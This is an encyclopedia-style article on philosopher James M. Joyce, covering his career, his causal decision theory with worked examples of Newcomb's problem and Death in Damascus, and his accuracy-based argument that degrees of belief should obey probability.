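# James M. Joyce: the philosopher, his decision theory and its use in debates about AI

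## Joyce's career and the ideas his work starts from

James M. Joyce is a philosopher at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor who works on rational choice and rational belief. His 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, is a standard statement of the view that people should judge their options by what those options would cause. His 1998 paper, "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism", defends the laws of probability as rules for belief, arguing that anyone who breaks them has less accurate beliefs than they could have. Researchers who study how artificial agents should choose also cite his work, often as the position they hope to improve on.

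### Career

Joyce earned two bachelor's degrees, in mathematics and philosophy, from John Carroll University in 1980. He held an adjunct post at the University of the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1990. He received his doctorate from Michigan in 1991 with a dissertation titled "The Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Decision Theory", which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates to 1992. Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, that these degrees should obey the laws of probability, and that a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected utility (roughly, the best average result, with likelier outcomes counting for more). To support the last claim, they prove representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Joyce argued in the dissertation that no account of rational choice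 is adequate without such a theorem, and a new one later became the main technical advance of his book.

Michigan hired him as an assistant professor when he finished the degree, and he has stayed there since. He became a full professor in 2006. In October 2012 the university announced his appointment as Cooper Harold Langford Collegiate Professor of Philosophy. The University Record's *Regents Roundup* (2022) lists a later term in that chair, from September 2022 to August 2027.

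On his web page, last updated in September 2011, Joyce described himself as a professor of both philosophy and statistics, with interests in causal reasoning, Bayesian approaches to statistics, and the use of "imprecise" probabilities to model states of belief. The statistics post had probably lapsed by July 2026. The list of appointments that the university's regents approved that month shows only philosophy for Joyce, though it shows second-department posts for many other professors, including a psychologist who is also a professor of statistics.

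The University of Michigan Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2026) lists Joyce's present title as Allan F. Gibbard Distinguished University Professor of Philosophy, effective September 1, 2026. The appointment was approved on July 16 (University of Michigan Regents, *July 2026 Regents’ Meeting*, 2026). He was one of six new holders that year, according to the University of Michigan's *James M. Joyce Recognized with Distinguished University Professorship*. These chairs are the university's most prestigious. They have no fixed term, and holders may keep the title in retirement. New professors choose the distinguished person their chair is named after, in consultation with the dean (Rackham Graduate School, *Distinguished University Professorships*). Joyce chose Gibbard, a colleague who had done as much as anyone to start the theory Joyce is known for defending.

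The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Joyce in 2024. Its profile, *James Michael Joyce*, places his work where epistemology (the theory of knowledge and belief), decision theory and the philosophy of science meet. It credits his 1999 book with resolving doubts about causal decision theory, and his later work with helping to bring formal and traditional epistemology together. An academy can be expected to be generous to those it honours, and "resolving" is stronger than the theory's critics would accept, but the profile's description of his areas of work is fair.

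Joyce's second honour was an invitation to give a John Dewey Lecture. The American Philosophical Association's *APA announces Spring 2025 prize winners* (2025) lists him as the 2026 lecturer for its Central Division, and Michigan Philosophy News' *The Grue* (2025) reported that he was due to speak at the division's February meeting in Chicago. A departmental newsletter from the University of Michigan describes a Dewey Lecture as a reflection on philosophy in America through the speaker's own intellectual history. This is an unusual genre for a technical philosopher. The same newsletter reported that Allan Gibbard would give one of the lectures in 2022.

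### Collaborators

Gibbard taught at the University of Michigan until he retired at the end of 2015, according to the university. He is best known for his theory of moral judgment, but the university also lists decision theory and social choice theory among his fields. He too came to philosophy from mathematics, his major at Swarthmore College, according to his curriculum vitae (Gibbard 2013). In 1978 he and William Harper published one of the founding papers of causal decision theory. Twenty years later he and Joyce wrote "Causal Decision Theory", a survey chapter for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*.

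Joyce and Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability at the Australian National University, wrote "Confirmation", a chapter in *The Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Science*. The chapter is about evidence that supports a conclusion without logically entailing it, as a positive test result supports the conclusion that a patient is ill. A theory of confirmation has to explain what "supports" means in general.

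Joyce wrote "Accuracy and the Imps" (2019) with Brian Weatherson, a Michigan colleague. The paper answers an objection to the idea that the whole point of belief is to be accurate. Suppose an imp offers to give you ten true beliefs if you adopt one false one. Critics argued that if accuracy is all that matters, you should accept, which seems a corrupt way to form a belief. Joyce and Weatherson replied that the critics had counted too few falsehoods. Someone who holds all eleven beliefs is also committed to ten false conjunctions, each joining the false claim to one of the true ones. The offer is therefore much worse than it looks, and a person who cares only about accuracy has no obvious reason to accept it.

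### Credence, utility and expected utility

Most of Joyce's writing assumes a simple numerical picture of a person making up their mind. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually a number from 0 to 1: a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow means taking rain to be somewhat less likely than not. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, averaged with weights given by their probabilities:

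EU(A) = c(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + c(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here A is the act, each S is a way the world might be, c is the person's credence, and u is the utility of doing A if S is the case.

Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if it rains. For someone with credence 0.4 in rain who values money dollar for dollar, buying it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × (−30), which is 10. Not buying has an expected utility of 0, so buying is better. But utility need not be proportional to money. If losing $30 would mean going without dinner, the person might assign that loss a utility of −60. The expected utility of buying would then be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × (−60), which is −8, so not buying would be better even though the person's credences are the same.

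Buying a ticket has no effect on the weather, so one number for the chance of rain serves for both options. In many decisions, though, the choice changes the chances. If a student values passing an exam at 100 and an evening off at 10, and her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not, then studying is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, while the evening off is worth 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 10 = 40. She would be wrong to argue that she should not study because, whether she passes or fails, she would be 10 better off for having had the evening. That argument ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

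The probabilities in the formula therefore have to depend on the act. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence it should be.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey replaced c(S), the credence that S is true, with the conditional probability c(S | A), the credence in S given that one does A. A person following this rule, known as evidential decision theory, treats each option as possible news about themselves and picks the one that would be the best news. Jeffrey wanted a theory of choice that never had to mention causes, which philosophers have found very hard to define. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that S would come about if one did A. Both theories give the student the same advice, since her studying is evidence that she will pass precisely because it helps her to pass. To separate the theories, one needs a case in which an act is a sign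 of something good but does nothing to produce it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday, a predictor that is 99% reliable about such choices put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Your choice now can't change what is in the boxes.

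| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential calculation treats your choice as news about the prediction. (For this, "99% reliable" has to mean that the predictor is right about 99% of people who take one box and also about 99% of those who take two; a good overall score could hide a poor record with one of the groups.) Letting utility equal dollars:

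- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Evidential reasoning favours taking one box by a huge margin. With these prizes, it would do so for any predictor whose reliability is above 50.05%.

In the causal calculation, the million is already in the box or absent, and your choice cannot affect which. The same credence p that it is there therefore applies to both options. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

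| Credence that the million is there | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever the opaque box contains. This argument has the same form as the student's bad argument for skipping her revision, but it has the true premise that hers lacked, which is that the act makes no difference to which state one is in. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to do well would advise taking both, whatever was inside.

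People who favour taking one box usually point out that, over many rounds, those who do so average about $990,000, while those who take both average about $11,000. They find it odd to call the poorer group the rational one. Causal decision theorists answer that the comparison is unfair, because the million was there for most of the first group and few of the second. Someone who took both boxes and left with $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one. Neither side has found an argument that the other feels obliged to accept, and the disagreement depends largely on whether rationality should be judged by how well a type of person does or by what a particular person could have done with the options available.

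The same structure can arise without a fanciful predictor. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a gene both gives people a taste for tobacco and causes the disease. Suppose also that the gene always leads to cancer, and that the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry the gene, smoking is worth 1 − 50 = −49 on evidential reasoning and abstaining is worth −10. Evidential reasoning therefore seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's genes, even though smoking doesn't change them. On causal reasoning, smoking comes out ahead by 1, however likely one thinks it is that one has the gene.

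Evidential theorists have a good reply to this version. The gene works by producing a craving, which a person can notice before deciding whether to smoke. Once they have taken the craving into account, lighting a cigarette gives them no more evidence about the gene, so the two theories agree. The reply, which Ellery Eells did most to develop, is less convincing against Newcomb's original case, where the predictor may be detecting something that introspection does not reveal.

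Jeffrey tried another solution, ratificationism, under which a person should choose only an act that still looks best on the assumption that they have already decided on it. If you have decided to take one box, the predictor has very probably foreseen that, so p is about 0.99. On the bottom line of the table, taking both is then better by $1,000, so taking one box no longer looks best. If you have decided to take both, p is about 0.01 and taking both is still $1,000 better, so the decision stands. Jeffrey seemed to have reached the causal theorist's answer, taking both boxes, without using the concept of a cause.

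Jeffrey later lost confidence in the proposal and came to think that Newcomb problems might not be real decisions. In "Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?", which PhilPeople dates to 2006, Joyce argued that Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism were not compelling, but also that the proposal had always relied on causal ideas. The calculation above shows why one might think so. It holds p fixed while comparing what would happen if you carried out your decision with what would happen if you departed from it at the last moment. The natural reason for holding p fixed is the belief that a late change of mind cannot alter the earlier prediction.

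## His causal decision theory

### What Joyce inherited

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the basic idea of causal decision theory in 1972, in a letter to David Lewis. To judge an act, he suggested, use the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would result". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978, made the proposal public and developed it. Their formula is

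U(A) = P(if I did A, S₁ would result) × u(A, S₁) + P(if I did A, S₂ would result) × u(A, S₂) + …

In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, the million would be there" is as probable as "if I took both, the million would be there", so the formula ranks taking both boxes higher.

The formula has a problem when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines a ticket that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If the coin is truly random, perhaps neither "if you bought the ticket, you would win" nor "if you bought the ticket, you would lose" is true. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of zero, the same as not buying it, even though buying it guarantees a loss of at least $99.

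Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided this by building the causal facts into the states. Each of Lewis's states is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend on what you do, and you weight these hypotheses by your ordinary credence in them. But the answer then depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you describe Newcomb's problem using the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences 0.99 and 0.01, the calculation gives the same result as the evidential one and favours taking one box. Lewis knew this and allowed only his favoured division. Joyce thought this restriction made the theory hard to use in real life, where people rarely have such detailed hypotheses in mind.

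Joyce and Gibbard (1998), in *Causal decision theory*, surveyed these versions, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which your accomplice is a twin who thinks as you do. Informing on Twin shortens your sentence whatever Twin does, but it is also a sign that Twin is informing on you. Nearly 20 years later, they added in a note that newer work on causal models, by Judea Pearl and others, offered much better ways to represent causal beliefs, though they thought the theory's basic structure had survived.

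### The missing theorem

Joyce's main complaint in 1999 was that causal decision theory lacked a satisfactory representation theorem. A typical axiom in such a theorem requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also to prefer A to C. Ideally, only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce kept his dissertation's view that a decision theory needs such a theorem, because without one it is unclear whether its notion of expected utility makes sense across a wide range of decisions.

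Many causal theorists assumed they could adapt the theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but Joyce argued that Savage's theory was inadequate. A well-known difficulty is that Savage's axioms require preferences about acts that have the same outcome in every state, including an act that gives you a dry picnic even if it pours. Brad Armendt had published a theorem specifically for causal decision theory in 1986, but Joyce found neither it nor any other available theorem fully acceptable.

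Jeffrey's evidential theory was supported by a theorem of the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which Joyce admired. Decision theorists therefore seemed to face a choice between, in Joyce's words, "an ill-founded theory with true consequences" and a well-founded one with false consequences.

Even Bolker's theorem had a gap, since it did not settle what the person believes. Take someone whose preferences are about possible news of tomorrow's weather, with no news at all set at a value of 0. Here are two descriptions of her state of mind:

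| News | Probability (first) | Value (first) | Probability (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 |

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a vaguer piece of news is the average of the values of the cases it leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. "Sun or cloud" is worth 1/3 on the first description and 3/7 on the second, and "cloud or rain" is worth −1/3 and −3/5. But both descriptions rank every possible piece of news in the same order, so we cannot tell from her preferences whether she thinks sun is as likely as rain or three times as likely. In the second description, a stronger dislike of rain makes up for a lower credence in it.

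In general, replacing each probability P(X) with P(X) × (1 + kV(X)) and each value V(X) with V(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + kV(X)) keeps the ranking the same for any small number k (the table uses k = 0.5). This works unless values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Joyce's remedy was to also ask the person which things she thinks more likely. If she says that sun and rain are equally likely, the second description is wrong. His theorem puts axioms on these comparisons as well as on preferences, and together they yield a single probability function and utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. This was the first unique representation within Jeffrey's framework. It won't satisfy anyone who hoped to define belief in terms of choice, because it includes judgements of likelihood in its starting data.

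### Two kinds of supposing

To extend the result to causal decision theory, Joyce wrote both theories as versions of one formula:

V(A) = P(S₁ supposing A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ supposing A) × u(A, S₂) + …

This is a special case of a rule for the value of any news X to someone who is supposing that they do A:

V(X supposing A) = the sum, over all states S, of [P(S and X, supposing A) / P(X supposing A)] × u(A, S)

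Setting X equal to A gives the simpler formula. A rational person picks the act with the highest value on the supposition that they do it.

The two theories use different kinds of supposition, as a standard example about John F. Kennedy's assassination shows. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is much bolder, and most people reject it. In the first, we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy as if we had learned it, and keep the rest of our evidence. In the second, we imagine a world in which he didn't shoot Kennedy but which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. Jeffrey's theory uses the first kind of supposition to evaluate acts, and the causal theory uses the second.

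Joyce opens his book with a spoof that shows the difference. He tells the reader that a "patsy gene" causes both an interest in decision theory and a lifetime of bad decisions. Everyone who reads on to page 3 has the gene, and everyone who stops before then lacks it. The odds are 50 to 1 that you don't have it, so your credence that you do is about 0.02. You have to decide whether to turn the page.

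If you treat supposing that you turn the page like learning that you do, you discard every possibility in which you stop, and the probability that you have the gene rises to 1. The causal theorist instead uses an operation Lewis called imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility in which you stop to the most similar possibility in which you turn the page. You lack the gene in the first, so you also lack it in the second, and the probability that you have it stays at 0.02. Suppose the gene is worth −100 and the pleasure of reading on is worth 1. On the evidential calculation, turning the page is worth −99 and stopping is worth 0. On the causal calculation, turning is worth −1 and stopping is worth −2, so you should read on.

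Imaging also handles the two earlier difficulties. It can split a possibility's probability between several equally similar ones, so that half goes to heads and half to tails, which gives the $100 ticket a sensible expected value of −$99.50. It also makes taking both boxes better by $1,000 whether you describe Newcomb's problem in terms of what is in the box or whether the prediction is right. If p is your credence that the million is there, the probability of a right prediction is p supposing that you take one box and 1 − p supposing that you take both.

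Joyce proved a theorem for the general formula, and therefore for both evidential and causal decision theory, so evidential theorists could no longer claim better foundations. He also conceded to Jeffrey that "all value is a kind of news value", though he held that not all of it matters for choosing what to do.

The theorem does not show which kind of supposition to use when making a decision. Joyce relied on other arguments for that, chiefly Newcomb-type cases. The theorem also leaves open which possibilities count as similar, which depends on a person's causal beliefs. Gallow points out that Joyce preferred to read these probabilities as being about what would happen if one acted, so that his theory depends on counterfactuals at least as much as on a concept of causation.

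A more general worry about all such theorems is that people's preferences may not match their credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes someone whose bets on a coin fit a 60% credence in heads, although the evidence has led them to a credence of 40%. Their preferences may still obey every axiom, so a theorem about preferences alone would assign them the 60% credence and show at most that their choices are consistent with each other. Joyce's extra questions about likelihood give the person a way to reveal the mismatch.

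A 2001 review of the book in the *Philosophical Review* praised it for clarifying both causal and non-causal decision theory, and recommended it for graduate courses. Isaac Levi, reviewing it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2000, objected that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do. His objection became more important when Joyce turned to cases in which those probabilities affect which option the theory recommends.

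### Choices that undermine themselves

Gibbard and Harper had already found a hard case for their own theory. In it, you are in Damascus, and Death has an appointment with you tonight, either there or in Aleppo. Death decided where to wait by predicting where you would be, and is never wrong. Whichever city you choose, your choice gives you reason to think that Death is there and that you should choose the other.

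Suppose survival is worth 1 and the journey to Aleppo has a value of −0.1. Let x be your credence that you will go to Aleppo, which is also your credence that Death is there. Going to Aleppo is worth (1 − x) − 0.1, or 0.9 − x, and staying in Damascus is worth x. When x is 0.2, going is worth 0.7 and staying is worth 0.2. But once you notice that you favour Aleppo, you should think it more likely that you will go, and so more likely that Death is there.

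Joyce took a model of this process from Skyrms. At each step, you multiply the probability of each act by its expected utility and divide by the average expected utility of your options. Starting at 0.2, x goes to about 0.467, then 0.448, then 0.450. It settles at 0.45, a deliberational equilibrium where both cities have an expected utility of 0.45 and further deliberation changes nothing.

Joyce argued in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012), and again in a 2018 chapter on Newcomb's problem, that you should act on your expected utilities only when you have reached such a state. He gives the reasoning in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, slides for a 2009 talk in Groningen, where he writes, "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" Causal decision theory specifies how to rate your options given your present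 beliefs. Before you act on the ratings, you should have used all the available evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence from your own inclinations. The ratings should also be compatible with confidence that you will do what they favour. Neither condition holds at x = 0.2.

At equilibrium, either city is a permissible choice. Unlike some other defenders of causal decision theory, Joyce does not interpret the 0.45 as a plan to toss a weighted coin. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that those defenders often calculate expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

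Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007) offers a harder test. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 1 if he isn't a psychopath and −9 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also his credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.95 if he learned that he was going to press, and 0.05 if he learned that he wasn't.

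Paul starts out sure that he won't press, so pressing is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. Egan concluded that under causal decision theory he should press, which seems crazy. Joyce answers that Paul has stopped thinking too soon. Finding that he favours pressing is evidence that he is a psychopath. If he became certain that he would press, the value of pressing would fall to −8.5. He reaches equilibrium when he gives himself a 0.1 chance of being a psychopath and about a 0.056 chance of pressing, which makes both options worth 0.

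This removes the charge that the theory requires Paul to press, but the theory still permits him to. Most people who share Egan's intuition think that not pressing is the only rational choice. Joyce can add that the probabilities at equilibrium measure how strongly Paul is drawn to each option, and he leans heavily against pressing. This reply is weaker than it looks, because in other cases the agent can lean towards acting. In another of Egan's cases, an assassin may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. On Joyce's figures, the equilibrium probability of shooting is 0.6 if the assassin holds fixed what shooting indicates about the lesion, and 0.4 if he holds fixed how the lesion affects behaviour. Joyce was inclined towards the second method but admitted that he had no principled argument against the first.

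### Picking, and paying for it

At equilibrium, your reasons don't settle which option to take, but you still have to act. Joyce called the last step "picking", an arational process for selecting among equally good options. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, thinks the theory goes wrong at this step. He describes a case, based on one of Ahmed's, in which you must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the vial she expected you to choose. For a tiny fee, you can toss a coin to decide, and she cannot predict how it will land.

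At equilibrium each vial seems 50% likely to be poisoned, no worse than the coin, so causal decision theory forbids paying the fee. Yet people who pick for themselves die 60% of the time, while those who use the coin die 50% of the time. Joyce replied that the coin seems appealing because we confuse two problems. If you first had to choose between the coin and picking a vial later, you should take the coin, because you would be judging your future pick from outside, as something correlated with the poison. If both vials and the coin are available at once, "picking" is not one of your options. Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, found this defence compelling in many ways but could not see why the difference matters, since in both problems the picking happens after the reasoning ends and is biased towards poison.

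The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put a similar problem to Joyce in conversation. According to *Death in Damascus*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, someone at a 50–50 equilibrium will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if they survive, provided the ticket is part of the same decision as where to go. Death always finds them, so they lose the dollar. If the seller offered the ticket beforehand, as a separate decision, a causal reasoner would expect to die in either city and turn it down. As with the vials, causal decision theory's advice depends on whether one choice comes before the other.

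Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a way to exploit this weakness for profit in "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that you would buy both, so you must think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so if you follow causal decision theory, you buy it. But a buyer finds the money only 25% of the time, so the average purchase loses 25 cents. Looking for an equilibrium does not help, because even when you are equally inclined to buy either box, buying either one looks profitable.

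In a second version, the seller comes the day before and offers, for 20 cents, not to show you the boxes. You foresee that you would buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so you pay. You have lost money for certain, although you could have kept it all by refusing both offers. A causal theorist can reply that rationality applies to each choice separately, and that someone who cannot control tomorrow's choice today is sensible to pay to avoid it. That reply is reasonable, but it does not help with the first version, which involves only one choice. There, the causal theorist can say only that one of the boxes contains $3, so the buyer had a profitable option but could not tell which it was.

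### Can people predict their own choices?

All of Joyce's equilibrium calculations use a credence about what one will do, and Levi denied that people can have such a credence while deciding. He took credences to be the rates at which a person would bet. If you can decide whether to go to Aleppo, you can bet on going and then go, so we can't learn what you believe from the rate at which you would bet. Joyce replied in 2002 that this shows only that betting is a bad way to measure such beliefs, since a bet on your own act can change how likely you are to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way a thermometer can alter the temperature of the liquid it measures.

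Joyce also argued in 2002 that causal decision theory doesn't need these credences, because its formula contains no probabilities of acts. It doesn't need them in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever you expect to do, but the equilibrium approach to Death in Damascus does. His defence of the theory therefore came to depend more on his other claim, that people can legitimately have such credences. In 2007 he argued that a person who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence about them, because deciding to stay in Damascus, for example, is itself new and very good evidence that she will stay.

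Levi (2007) maintained his position in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Liu and Price later argued that Levi and Joyce disagreed mostly about words such as "belief" and "prediction", and that Joyce accepted the most plausible form of Levi's thesis.

### What counts as a Newcomb problem

Joyce's 2018 chapter also tried to stop philosophers from arguing about different problems under one name. He gave five conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem:

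1. Each option goes with a type of brain state, and you are certain that you will take the option if and only if you were in that state at an earlier time.
2. You believe that the prediction is correlated with that earlier brain state.
3. The predictor fills the boxes in line with the prediction, and nothing can change them afterwards.
4. The prediction is reliable for each option, and nothing you know while deciding alters that.
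5. You are still free to think again and choose either option.

Gallow reported the first two. The other three follow *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), by the Toronto statistician Neal, which matches Joyce's conditions to a longer list of its own. The definition excludes some well-known positions. Price and Liu, for instance, think that choosing one box in some sense causes the earlier prediction, so by Joyce's standard they are discussing something else.

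Neal objects to the first two conditions. He argues that a predictor might do well enough using someone's age or school grades, and that examining a brain would not by itself guarantee accuracy. He describes predictors that people could build today and that would be accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to disagree. He concludes that taking both boxes is right in those cases. But he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts in full. If a simulated person is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines what goes into the box. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. A defender of Joyce's definition could reply that this is no longer a Newcomb problem, because the chooser can't be sure that the prediction has already been made.

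## His work on rational belief

### Why credences should obey the laws of probability

In his decision theory, Joyce assumed that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. A claim that must be true gets a credence of 1, and no claim gets a negative credence. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. Philosophers call credences that obey these laws coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1, but explaining what is wrong with being incoherent is harder.

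The older answer, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain, she should think the same of a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Arguments from representation theorems lead to the same conclusion, but they too start from preferences.

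In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) agreed with critics that losing money may be a reason to change your beliefs but has no bearing on whether they are true. He thought the best reply came from Brian Skyrms, who argued that the bets merely illustrate an inconsistency, since an incoherent person values the same payoff differently depending on how it is described. But that inconsistency is in her preferences, and Joyce wanted to show that her beliefs were defective even if she never bet.

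### The 1998 argument

Joyce started from Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. If a baseball player gets five hits, guesses of two and three are both wrong, but three is the better estimate. An estimate can also be a number that the quantity could never equal, such as 3.27 hits. Joyce treated a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the claim's actual truth value.

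The argument has three steps:

1. Any reasonable measure of inaccuracy has certain properties.
2. On any measure with those properties, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case.
3. It is irrational to hold credences when some alternative is certain to be more accurate.

Squared error is one such measure. You take the distance between each credence and the truth value, square it, and add up the results.

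| Credences | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in no rain | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 in rain, 0.5 in no rain | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

A graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other shows why this always works. The coherent pairs form a straight line between (1, 0), the truth if it rains, and (0, 1), the truth if it doesn't. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends. The move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) reduces the squared distance to each end by exactly 0.02, the squared length of the move.

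De Finetti had already proved the theorem for squared error, which he used to set money penalties for people who reported their credences. People who care about money have reason to avoid a penalty however it is calculated, but someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to avoid it only if it measures inaccuracy. Joyce therefore had to say what conditions a measure of inaccuracy must meet, and he gave six.

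Joyce sets six conditions on how inaccuracy is measured. Inaccuracy should vary smoothly with credences and grow without limit as they move away from the truth. It should depend only on credences and truth values. Moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest fixed, should always reduce inaccuracy, and equal distances from the truth should count equally. The last two conditions concern compromises between two equally inaccurate sets of credences. The halfway point should be more accurate than either set, and a compromise that leans towards one set should be as accurate as one that leans equally far towards the other.

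The condition about moving closer to the truth is enough to rule out calibration, a measure that Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony had used in earlier arguments of this kind. You are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims to which you give a credence of 0.7 are true. Suppose that the first two of four claims are true and the last two are false. Someone who gives all four a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives them 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 is closer to the truth on every claim but has a slightly worse calibration score, because the only claim to which she gives 0.1 is false.

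The third step uses a principle from decision theory, that an option is irrational if another would be better however the world turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls this principle Naive Dominance.

### The dispute over the measure

Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce had given no good reason to reject a simpler measure of inaccuracy, the distance between credence and truth. On that measure, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total error of 1 whether or not the claim is true, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Joyce's argument then fails, because the person with incoherent credences is no less accurate than the person with coherent ones.

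Joyce replied in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) with the example of a fair die. The sensible credence for each face is 1/6. One face will come up, so the total distance from the truth is 5/6 for that face plus 1/6 for each of the other five, or about 1.67. Someone who gives every face a credence of 0 has a total distance of only 1. Maher's measure therefore rates beliefs that can't all be true as more accurate than the sensible ones. Squared error ranks the two correctly, with about 0.83 for the sensible credences and 1 for the others.

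This is a strong reply to Maher's measure, but Joyce conceded that his own conditions were "not all well justified" and that he had assumed more than he needed. Maher and Allan Gibbard had attacked the condition about leaning equally far towards two sets. Joyce's new theorem drops that condition and applies when exactly one of a list of possibilities is true. It requires only that the measure be finite and continuous, that moving credences closer to the truth always make them more accurate, and that no coherent credences be less accurate than a rival set in every possible case. He defended the last condition by pointing out that, for any coherent set of credences, you could learn that they match the objective chances and know nothing else relevant. Those credences would then plainly be the right ones to hold.

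In a note on a copy of the paper, he later corrected his statement of that condition. It should also exclude a rival that ties with coherent credences in every case. With only two possibilities, Maher's measure produces ties like the one above and so satisfies the condition as first printed, even though nothing beats 0.6 and 0.6 on that measure.

A sceptic can still complain that the new condition protects coherent credences from the start but not incoherent ones. Joyce answered that even people who doubt that coherence is compulsory should hesitate to call it forbidden. That seems right, but they may also want to allow some incoherent credences, such as 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain when the evidence is patchy. The theorem shows that no measure meeting Joyce's other conditions can allow both. Sceptics therefore have to choose, and Joyce's example of known chances is a good reason to choose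 coherence.

Aaron Bronfman found another gap. Different measures of accuracy may favor different coherent replacements, so there may be no single set of credences that is better on all of them. Joyce compared this to two theories of human flourishing, one ranking Sydney above Boston above Coober Pedy and the other reversing the order. Both theories imply that a Bostonian would do better somewhere in Australia, but not in the same place. Joyce replied that the problem disappears if one measure is correct in any given context, even if we don't know which.

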